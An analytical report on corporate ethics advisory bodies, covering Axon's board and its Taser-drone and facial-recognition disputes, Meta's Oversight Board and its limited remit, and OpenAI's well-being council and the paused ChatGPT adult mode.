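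In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four members in favor thought the safeguards reduced the harm enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many lives were at stake. The majority accepted that Axon was willing to implement safeguards but did not trust the police to follow them. Many forces fail to enforce their own rules, and the law often shields officers from the consequences of breaking them. A successful pilot would also lead to wider sales among some 18,000 police agencies, which vary greatly in quality. Axon could vet an agency, but it could not know which officers that agency would later hire, and officers dismissed for misconduct often find work at other agencies.

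The majority's argument is strong against general sale but weaker against a pilot, which could have started with well-run agencies and shown whether the rules held. The majority answered that a pilot is hard to contain, because competitors might copy the product without the safeguards and police forces might get used to armed drones. Either way, the vote was useful to Axon because it produced both a recommendation against the project and a list of conditions to observe if it went ahead. The members knew that Axon might overrule them, and they had begun the public report explaining their reasons when Axon made its announcement.

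### The announcement after Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Smith said, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality" (quoted in Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

This plan was very different from the one the board had reviewed. Drones would be kept in schools and other public places, possibly behind ceiling covers, until a remote operator launched one at a gunman with the help of a network of surveillance cameras. The board had briefly discussed using the drones in schools but had never assessed the idea or written safeguards for it. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

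Board members learned of the announcement only days in advance. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, which reprints two Associated Press reports, says they quickly wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable". Friedman said they had begged Axon not to go ahead. He called the idea "crackpot" because a drone cannot fly through a closed door and every classroom would need one. Smith suggested drones might travel through vents. Members also pointed out that mass shooters often wear body armor, which can make a Taser useless.

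Smith said he had listened to the board and disagreed. He argued that the board existed to advise, that the decision was his, and that Axon had not launched a product. "Our board is not a whitewash", he told the Associated Press. Some evidence supported him. Axon tweeted the board's dissent soon after its own announcement, whereas Google never gave its council the chance to disagree with it in public. Axon's announcement, as reprinted by UAS Vision, also disclosed that the board had held a vote before the shootings.

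Smith's reason for not waiting is less convincing. He said that if he held the idea back for six months, the pain of the shooting would fade and people would "focus a lot more on what could go wrong". That explains why he wanted a sympathetic audience, but an ethics board's job is to examine what could go wrong. By Friedman's account, Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to sell, so a few more weeks of consultation would have delayed only the publicity. The lack of a product also does not settle whether Axon kept its promise, because it had promised the board a discussion when it was "considering" a risky technology, and the school plan was well past that stage.

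Nine members resigned on Monday 6 June. In their Policing Project statement, they said they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead with armed drones and mass surveillance. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner".

Press counts of the board's members and of the resignations vary, but Friedman and colleagues report that nine of twelve members resigned, and a board of twelve fits the 8–4 vote. On those figures, at least one of the four members who had supported the police pilot also resigned, so the resignations were more than a protest by the majority against losing the argument over drones.

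Axon paused the project after it knew the members were leaving. The Fronteras Desk report of 6 June places the resignations before the halt, and in his statement that day Smith expressed regret that members had "chosen to withdraw" before Axon could address their technical questions. The members later wrote that Axon had announced the pause "in light of these resignations". This sequence is strong evidence that the resignations led Axon to pause the project after months of advice and several days of pleading had failed. It does not prove that the resignations alone were responsible, because the plan was also attracting ridicule and alarm from people unconnected to the board.

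### Armed drones since the pause

In a statement carried by Fronteras Desk, Axon said it would pause the drone while it consulted more widely, but did not say it would abandon the idea. Friedman and colleagues reported that by January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win acceptance for armed drones. The nine former members published their report that month, but their secrecy agreements still limited them to discussing what Axon had already made public.

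In April 2023, ten months after the pause, Axon said on its website that it saw opportunities to put less-lethal weapons on robots "on a longer time horizon". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots for police and military use. Some of its machines could already make a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to distract people. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* treats the purchase as a sign that the armed drone plan was still alive, though Axon may also have wanted the drones for other uses, such as searching buildings.

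Axon continued to argue for the weapon. In 2023, a charitable foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing armed drones. Axon replied that police could probably have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analyzed. That would be a large benefit if true, but Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. The figure also covers only fatal shootings, whereas the board's main worry was how police would use drones in encounters where nobody would otherwise have fired a gun.

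In September 2023 an Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring the idea of a Taser drone in its research program, mainly for public safety agencies, and had no product for sale. There is no public sign that Axon has since sold one or given up the idea.

Axon consulted the board properly about the police drone but rejected its advice. It hardly consulted the board about the school drone, and paused that project only after most of the members had left. The pause probably embarrassed Axon somewhat and slowed its work a little, but the company gave up no existing sales. Research had resumed by the following spring, though the halt to drones in schools may have lasted longer, since the spokesperson said that interest was highest elsewhere.

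### The council that replaced the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations, and in September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The council replaced both the ethics board and the Community Advisory Coalition, a group of community leaders that Axon had set up at the board's urging. It can advise Axon on what the company calls "a limited number of products per year", but there is no sign that it can block a product. The shareholders complained in their proposal that Smith had not committed to following the council's advice.

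Axon calls the council independent in its press releases, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The company's website had no reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make members available for interview. The old board's reports were also gone from the site, and their former address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drone.

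The old board worked from published principles, chose much of its own agenda and told the public when Axon rejected its advice. The council might be giving Axon blunt advice in private, and that sometimes works, but nobody outside Axon can check whether it does. If members disagreed with Axon about a product, the public would probably learn of it only if one of them resigned or leaked it.

### Facial recognition in Edmonton

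Axon returned to facial recognition in December 2025, with the Edmonton Police Service in Alberta, Canada. From 3 December, up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with police photographs whenever the officer was actively recording. Officers received no alerts, and specially trained colleagues would review the footage later to see whether the software had worked, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The service planned to run the trial for the rest of the month, in daylight only, and to delete the still images afterwards.

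The software searched two watch lists. One held 6,341 people the police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or risk of escape. The other added 724 people wanted on at least one serious criminal warrant. Together they make up about 0.7% of a city of a million, so the rate of false positives is very important. If the cameras scan 10,000 faces and listed people appear in proportion to their numbers, about 70 of those faces will be theirs. If the software wrongly flags one unlisted person in a hundred, it will produce about 99 false matches, compared with at most 70 true ones. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about ten false matches.

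On 2 December, Smith (2025) made the case for the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*. He wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, but that it had since become "significantly more accurate", oversight rules were clearer, and police still wanted it to find dangerous fugitives and missing people. He called the trial "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". He said Axon would tune the software to avoid misidentifying people even if it missed some who were on the list, and a human would check every match. He also said that testing outside the United States would help Axon prepare for later evaluations, including American ones.

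Some of this follows the 2019 advice. The board had said that false positives were the greater worry when police were looking for suspects, and Axon set its software accordingly. The board had also preferred cameras that did not keep the faces they scanned, and Smith promised to discard faces that resembled nobody on the watch list. However, he wrote that each agency would draw up its own list. The board had refused to endorse systems that customers could fully customize, because it feared that police would gradually find new uses for them. Axon's approach limits customization, but it lets agencies choose whom to look for, which is one of the most important settings.

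Friedman objected to how Axon had gone about it. "A pilot is a great idea", he told the Associated Press in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, but he saw none of the transparency or accountability that should come with one. He said Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead". He wanted the company to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since the board rejected it. He also thought elected lawmakers should decide whether to use it, rather than the police and certainly not the supplier.

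The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the city's police, reviewed a planned facial recognition trial with Axon in September 2025 and raised no objection, because it was only a test. But Diane McLeod, Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, did not receive the required privacy assessment until 2 December, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. She said the police needed her approval first. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for a response. McLeod answered that "there is no exception in the act for pilots" and warned that the trial might end before she had finished her review.

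Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, from April 2026, reports that a "critical fault" stopped the trial's matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks in January. It also identifies the software's supplier as Corsight AI, which Axon had declined to name in December. Corsight had received a mark of trust from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment, but Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using its software after an early assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The head of the police commission still expected a report from the Edmonton police before any further step, and no error rates from the trial were public.

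There is also little sign so far that the trial has become a general product. When Ottawa's police board approved a C$27.2 million contract for Axon cameras in June 2026, its risk documents stated that the cameras would not use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026).

### Who decides that the technology is ready

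Axon answers the charge that it broke its word by saying that it paused because the technology was poor and is now carefully testing something better. The wording of 2019 supports this, because Axon promised not to sell face matching on body cameras "at this time". More than six years later, it was running a test, with no alerts to officers and no product on sale. The board had also said that accuracy claims mean little unless they come from real-world use, and a trial on patrol is one way to measure accuracy there. The board's conditions would have had no purpose if Axon could never reconsider face matching.

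But Axon has not shown that it meets the board's conditions, which were far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups before any use on body cameras. Smith's post gives no error rates. In December 2025, Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all such systems and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". A silent trial to measure that problem would be reasonable if the company published the results. Until Axon or the Edmonton police publish them, outsiders cannot check the claim that the technology has improved.

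The board had planned to decide for itself whether the conditions were met and, if they were, to take up the larger ethical question. It had won the 2019 commitment but no longer existed by 2025, so Axon alone decided when the commitment's "at this time" had ended. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but he did not say what the council had advised, whether any member had objected, or whether Axon had consulted it before choosing Edmonton.

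## Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings within a narrow remit

Google cancelled its advisory council after nine days, and Axon's board could do little more than state its views. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gave its Oversight Board funding held in a trust, protection against dismissal and the power to overrule the company on individual posts. The board took its first cases in 2020 and was still publicly criticizing Meta in October 2026. But Meta kept the right to write the rules the board applies, which has mattered more than any single ruling.

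### How the board is built

Meta pays into the trust and cannot take the money back. The trust works through a separate company, which hires the staff and contracts with board members, so none of them works for Meta. Under the Oversight Board (2025) bylaws, Meta selects the trustees, who run that company with the board's co-chairs and approve its budget. The trustees may not interfere with the board's judgment about content.

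Meta chose the first co-chairs and picked the other founding members jointly with them. The board now finds and votes on its own candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Schuett and colleagues recommend similar protection, which Google's 2019 council lacked.

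A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board decides which cases to hear. If it orders Meta to restore or remove a post, Meta has seven days to comply, unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but Meta decides whether it has the technical capacity to act on them.

Beyond its binding rulings, the board can only advise, either by attaching recommendations to a ruling or by giving an opinion on a policy when Meta asks for one. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to follow the advice. Under the Oversight Board (2023) charter, members must judge posts by Meta's own policies and values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression, and have only the powers it lists. They have no say over WhatsApp, Messenger or private messages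 on Instagram. Meta can also decline a request for information if it decides that the board doesn't reasonably need it. When the charter first came out, Spandana Singh of New America, a think tank, objected that it failed to give the board "a meaningful policy role".

The board's powers are fairly secure on paper. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members to amend its own part of the bylaws to take away an authority it has granted. DeepMind's health reviewers asked for a comparable safeguard but never got one.

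### Who counts the recommendations

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them, or about 260. That figure counts promises and feasibility studies as well as finished work. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "implementing in full" as covering anything that Meta has done or will do, and "implementing in part" as meaning that Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, some related work.

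Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* (2026) reports that Meta has "ultimately implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations, but does not explain who counted them or how. No published total of implemented recommendations is as reliable as the 80% figure appears to be.

Progress reports give a better idea of what happens after Meta makes a promise. For the second half of 2025, Meta reported on 89 recommendations. It classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and closed the other two without further action. One of those two called for a tool to correct users' violation notices when they cite the wrong rule. Meta had promised to implement it in part, but later decided that such errors were rare and the tool was not worth the resources.

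Meta also decides which recommendations to mark "complete", and the board often sets a stricter test. For example, the board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, to get access to its replacement within three weeks. It asked Meta to prove this with a list of former users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list on privacy grounds, described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete. The board also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta cited its conversations with users and a public log of changes, and marked that recommendation complete too.

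The Oversight Board does its own grading of how Meta carries out its advice, based on published evidence. In an early table, the board noted that Meta claimed to be fully implementing advice on breast cancer posts, which Meta's software had wrongly flagged as nudity, but had published nothing to show it. The board's grades can differ from Meta's even if both are honest, because Meta grades its effort and the board wants proof of a result.

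### From two fake images to a wider rule

In July 2024 the board ruled on sexually explicit AI images of two female public figures, one from India and one from the United States. Meta had originally left up the image of the Indian woman and taken down the image of the American. The board said both should be removed.

Those orders applied to two pictures, but the board also recommended changes to the rules for all such pictures. Meta banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" as a form of bullying. The board wanted the ban moved to the policy on adult sexual exploitation, which covered intimate images shared without consent. It also wanted Meta to treat evidence that AI had made or altered an image as a sign that the person shown had not consented. The old policy applied to images that were non-commercial or made in a private setting, which makes little sense when nobody took a photograph.

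Meta at first said only that it was assessing whether it could do this. In October 2025, about 15 months after the ruling, it changed the exploitation policy to state that the ban on such imagery includes "digitally created or AI-generated imagery". It also specified that users may not promote "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes of real people, even in posts that contain no nudity. But it left the photoshop ban in the bullying policy, so it did not meet the board's own test for that recommendation. Meta classed both recommendations as partly implemented and complete.

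The binding ruling gave the board a chance to examine the policy, and the bylaws then required Meta to respond to the board's wider advice. Meta's regular progress reports kept the subject under discussion for more than a year, when a company with no duty to reply could have dropped it. This pressure is modest, but Axon's advisers had no equivalent.

It is harder to tell what Meta gave up. Meta said part of the new wording clarified what it already prohibited. It also reported removing more than 344,000 ads for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, which presumably cost it some revenue, but it did not credit the board for the removals. The United States had meanwhile passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images when victims ask. The law gave Meta a strong reason to have a rule, and the board probably influenced where Meta put it and how it was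 worded.

The board has had less success with labels for AI content. In *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes*, Thubron credits earlier pressure from the board with an overhaul that changed Meta's "Made with AI" label to "AI info", though people complained that the new notices were vague and easy to miss. He also describes a fake video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. Several users reported it, but Meta did not review it, and it carried no high-risk label until the board stepped in.

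In September 2026 the board ruled on two more fake videos. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video that falsely showed a Scottish politician making hateful remarks about refugees. The other video ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education, and Meta removed it only after the board got involved. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta has made few changes to its labels and has not agreed to many of the board's recent recommendations on them. The board can order Meta to remove a particular video, but it can't make the company fund the detection and labeling needed to catch others.

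### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its third-party fact-checking program in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg argued that moderation had led to "too much censorship".

There is no public sign that Meta consulted the board first. The governing documents let Meta ask the board for advice on its policies but did not require it to ask before changing them. Axon's board was weaker overall, but Axon had at least promised to consult it. Meta's board could still rule on individual posts, but from then on it had to start from the new rules.

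In April 2025 the board rebuked Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In a ruling that month on posts supporting riots in Britain, the board asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume when false information could endanger the public, and to publish the results.

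Almost a year later, Meta was still "assessing feasibility". It said users were reaching agreement on notes faster, and that it was working out how best to share such information. It did not provide the comparison with fact-checkers that was the point of the request. A comparison might embarrass Meta if the notes were slower or less accurate, but it might also vindicate the change.

Meta did consult the board about expanding Community Notes outside the United States, and in November 2025 the board agreed to give an opinion. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the opinion would advise on which factors to consider in the international rollout and how to weigh them. The consultation came before a decision, but it concerned how to extend a policy that Meta had already adopted at home. In September 2026 the German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta*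 (2026) that the company would test the notes in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw benefits for free expression but warned about the loss of independent fact-checking.

The board has also begun to judge Meta by the company's own goals for the changes, which were to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. In a statement of 20 October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for removing the account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. The board could not see why No Kings was missing from cross-check, Meta's program of extra human review for important accounts. It also criticized Meta for wrongly applying its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election.

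After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs. Four years after the election, Meta still publishes counts of activity, such as the number of accounts it removes, but not how many mistakes it makes or how much it misses.

### Chatbots and AI models

The board has no formal role over Meta's chatbots or AI models, or over the safety framework that covers the most capable models. Its bylaws define content as material "created by users", which would not naturally include a chatbot's answer, and they exclude Meta's private messaging services. The board can rule on a Facebook post that contains an AI image, but it cannot order Meta to retrain the model that produced the image or to delay the release of a new one. Meta and the board could agree to add other services, but there is no public sign that they have done so for chatbots.

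The board wants a wider role and plans to look more closely at "the responsible deployment of AI tools and products", according to a news report (LexisNexis, 2025). In July 2026 the board published a study of ten models, including one of Meta's Llama models. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech, even though the researchers asked their questions from Australia, where no such restrictions applied. Meta had no part in the research. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the board has no formal way to influence the companies it tested, and that none has publicly shown interest in working with it. In October 2026 the board announced further research on how companies should use language models to moderate posts. On AI models, the board therefore works much like any other research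 group, though it is better known than most.

### Money until 2028

In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, committed $130 million to the board over six years, according to Fortune (2021). In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three more years. In May 2026 it added $13 million, which the board said would secure its work through 2028. That is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate, though the board's trust may have savings.

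The month before the extension, the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering ending the funding, according to Social Media Today. The trust protects what Meta has already paid, but nothing obliges Meta to pay more after 2028. So the board is safe from the kind of sudden closure that ended Google's council, but Meta can still let it run out of money.

There is no clear sign that this has made the board timid. It called Meta's rules on AI content inadequate four months after the new funding and issued its statement on elections a month later. Members may become more careful as 2028 approaches, but so far they have been blunter in public than Axon's new council.

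### Small decisions and large ones

Bietti's idea of a legitimacy buffer fits this board well. Meta follows the board's rulings on a few posts and can point to that compliance when it makes much larger decisions alone. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. If Meta wrongly removed only 0.01% of them, it would make tens of millions of mistakes, and a panel of five could review only a handful.

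Meta uses the board to support its reputation. Turner calls it an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" that regulators increasingly look to. In *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which covers the period when Meta relaxed its rules, Turner (2025) said that the board's influence was felt especially in work to reduce excessive enforcement. This was also Zuckerberg's stated aim in January. Meta could therefore present the board as an ally in a change that the board had criticized as hasty.

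The board's defenders can reply that it has won disclosures and policy changes that help far more people than the users in its cases. Following its guidance, Meta tells users more clearly when it removed their posts because of a government report. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Meta's instructions to moderators now state that forced marriage includes child marriage. In its five-year report, the board claimed to have secured more transparency and accountability, Dawn reported in December 2025.

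Some of the disclosures, though, resulted more from legislation than from the board. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump in 2021, the board asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta now calls that advice complete because it publishes such figures for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports. Users elsewhere did not get the figures the board asked for. The example also weakens the strongest version of the legitimacy argument. The EU passed the law while the board was already operating, so if the board was meant to keep regulation away, it failed in Europe.

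On balance, the board has done some good, as its defenders say, but within the limits that Meta's critics describe. Its advice has improved notices, definitions and individual rules, mostly where Meta had no strong objection. When Meta wanted to change its whole approach to moderation, the board could not use its binding power to intervene beforehand.

### What the binding power has achieved

Meta usually consults the board after acting, because a case begins with a decision Meta has already made. The board's opinion on using Community Notes outside the United States is a partial exception. As far as the public record shows, Meta did not consult the board before making its January 2025 changes.

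Binding rulings constrain Meta because it must obey them even when it disagrees, but complying on a single post takes almost no effort. The Board's advice on labels, election measures and the comparison with fact-checkers would require more, and Meta has put off or declined much of it. The new wording on AI-generated intimate images is an improvement, though new legislation was also pushing Meta in that direction.

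Meta can end the effect of a ruling on a post by rewriting the rule behind it. But the board has proved more durable than the Google and Axon bodies. It has funding through 2028, and Meta cannot dismiss members for their rulings, so the board can still say publicly when Meta has not kept a promise.

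## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chats

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI can only advise, whereas Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a post. In January 2026 the council's members reportedly all objected to a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and about two months later OpenAI put the plan on hold. Employees and investors were also objecting, the technology was not ready, and OpenAI was cutting other products at the same time, so this may not be one of the rare cases in which advisers stopped a product before its launch.

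### A council formed under pressure

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT acted as an enabler, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. On 2 September OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun convening a council of experts earlier that year. Later in September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry that covered OpenAI. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* links the council to that inquiry, but OpenAI had mentioned the council before the inquiry opened. The pressure may still explain why OpenAI formalized the council and named its members.

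OpenAI unveiled the council's eight members on 14 October 2025. Most were academics who study how technology affects mental health, emotions or child development. One of them, the public health expert Robert Ross, had already advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit work. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* notes that the council had no suicide prevention expert, a strange omission given the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI did have psychiatrists in its Global Physician Network, a separate pool of more than 250 doctors who help it test and improve its models.

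According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The September post had also promised them a say on "product, research, and policy decisions", which would include a plan for erotic chats. But OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but did not say that it would consult the council before risky launches or reply to its advice. The announcement mentioned no terms of office, protection against dismissal or right to publish. The council is also separate from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee the safety of its models.

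Some of the members had already advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company said their feedback had made the messages more caring. OpenAI already wanted to build the controls, so this advice was useful but did not constrain the company.

### From a ban to "adult mode"

OpenAI had banned erotic content since late 2021. Earlier that year, its executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's technology, was not safe for work. The game sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation that they had not asked for. This account comes from *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by *Hindustan Times* that relies heavily on unnamed people familiar with the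 matter.

OpenAI said publicly from mid-2024 that it was exploring how to allow erotica in "age-appropriate contexts". That year, before the council existed, some employees and executives proposed a range of pornographic products. Colleagues helped stop the proposals by objecting that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, revived the plan for erotic chats on the day the company unveiled the council. In a post on X, he claimed that the company had mitigated the "serious mental health issues" its products posed, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI launches expert council on mental well-being* (2025). He then announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The council had met once by then, to get to know the teams it would advise, and there is no public sign that Altman had asked its members about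 erotica first.

OpenAI originally planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. That month Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on ChatGPT's core, which pushed the launch into the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. This first delay came before the council's January meeting and had no obvious connection to its advice.

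OpenAI defended the feature by arguing that it should treat adults like adults. Some employees worried that a ban on erotica followed the same logic as older bans on culturally taboo subjects, such as LGBT content. Altman has also suggested that explicit content would probably bring growth and extra revenue. The company planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and a spokeswoman described the planned content as smut rather than pornography.

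### The January meeting

Council members had already expressed strong reservations when they met OpenAI's representatives in January for an update, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources. The company told them it was going ahead anyway. The sources said the members were unanimous and furious. Their main objections were that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach them. One member reportedly said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

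No minutes, written advice, or statements from the members about the meeting are public. The claim that they were "unanimous" therefore comes only from people whose names and positions readers don't know. Their account is plausible, though, because OpenAI's staff had identified similar dangers in internal documents that the newspaper reviewed: compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drive toward more extreme content, and the crowding out of offline relationships.

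The spokeswoman replied that OpenAI trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. The company also had a plan to monitor adult mode's long-term effects, good and bad. These replies address the worry about dependence, but users would have to trust safeguards whose effect on erotic conversations nobody outside the company had measured. The comparison with smut doesn't help much either, because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can answer the user and remember earlier conversations.

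On minors, the council could point to a case at another company. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after exchanging explicit messages with a Character.AI chatbot, according to a lawsuit that his mother filed and the company later settled.

### What the 12% figure means

OpenAI has a system that predicts from a user's behavior whether an account belongs to someone under 18. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

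Many of the 12 million children would never have tried to have erotic conversations. Business Today, summarizing a *Financial Times* report, says adult mode would probably also have required users to verify that they were over 18, which might have stopped teenagers whom the prediction system missed. How many would have got through depends on how strict that check would have been, and OpenAI never launched it for this purpose.

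The figure also has no published date, sample or method. The *Financial Times* separately put the error rate at over 10%. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. Parents can't learn from either statement how many teenagers the system misses. OpenAI could catch more of them by treating every doubtful account as a minor's, but it would then restrict more adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT mistook them for teens.

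### Why OpenAI put the plan on hold

In early March 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch again. A spokesman told Axios that the company wanted to work on things that mattered more to more users, such as intelligence and personalization. He said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Later that month OpenAI confirmed to the *Financial Times* that adult mode was "on hold" with no clear timeline, and said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

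The claim that the council stopped adult mode rests mainly on the order of events, and OpenAI kept planning the launch for weeks after the January meeting. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the advisers first in its headline, but the article says the decision followed concerns from employees and investors, and mentions the council's opposition as an earlier event. Business Today's summary of the same *Financial Times* report does not mention the council.

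On paper, employees had at least as much influence as the council, since they worked on the product and had documented its risks. Some questioned whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission, and a former senior employee told the *Financial Times* that the issue was part of why they left. Investors reportedly expected little profit from the feature compared with the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation and its standing with regulators. They had a recent example in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to make sexualized images of real women and apparent minors. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing and already faced lawsuits over users' deaths.

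OpenAI faced technical problems besides estimating users' ages. It had trained its models to avoid explicit material and now had to teach them to write it while still refusing scenes of abuse. According to Business Today, the company had difficulty filtering illegal or harmful material out of the training data. OpenAI might have postponed the launch for these reasons even if it had met no ethical objections.

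Strategy could explain the hold too. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes it as part of OpenAI's shift away from what it called "side quests" and towards business customers and a desktop "superapp". Less than a week earlier, the company had scrapped Sora, its video app, and a $1 billion partnership with Disney. If OpenAI was willing to give up Sora to narrow its focus, it probably would have postponed erotica without pressure from its advisers. However, a change of strategy doesn't explain why the company made the return of adult mode depend on research into emotional attachment. That condition is close to what the council had warned about and is the best evidence that its advice had some effect, although OpenAI's staff had raised the same worry.

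The council may also have influenced OpenAI through the press. The *Wall Street Journal* published its account of the January meeting after the early March delay and before the indefinite hold. The "suicide coach" remark was the kind of publicity that worries investors, and it may have made the launch harder to defend. If so, the leak helped stop the launch after the meeting itself had failed to. Similarly, Axon paused its Taser drone only after nine advisers had publicly resigned.

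A dated record of OpenAI's decision would settle much of this, especially if it showed what the company intended just before and just after the January meeting. Dated records of what investors said would show whether they were reacting to the council or had raised their doubts independently. It would also help to know the error rate OpenAI required for launch. If the age system met that standard and the company still held back, technical trouble could not be the whole reason. If OpenAI launches adult mode once it has spare engineers, without publishing the research, then the hold was mostly about priorities.

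The lawsuits may make some of these records public. On the present evidence, the council was probably one of several influences. There is no good reason to think that its objection was enough to stop the launch, or that the launch would have gone ahead without the objection.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her before it announced the indefinite hold. Thubron reports that the company attributed the dismissal to an allegation that she had discriminated on the basis of sex, and said that her opposition to the feature was not the reason. She denies the allegation.

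Outsiders cannot tell from the public record which account is right. An employee who criticizes a product can also face a genuine complaint, and a company can use a complaint to get rid of a critic. To tell which happened here, outsiders would need information that isn't public: when the complaint was made and when she raised her objections, what any investigation found, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who supported the product.

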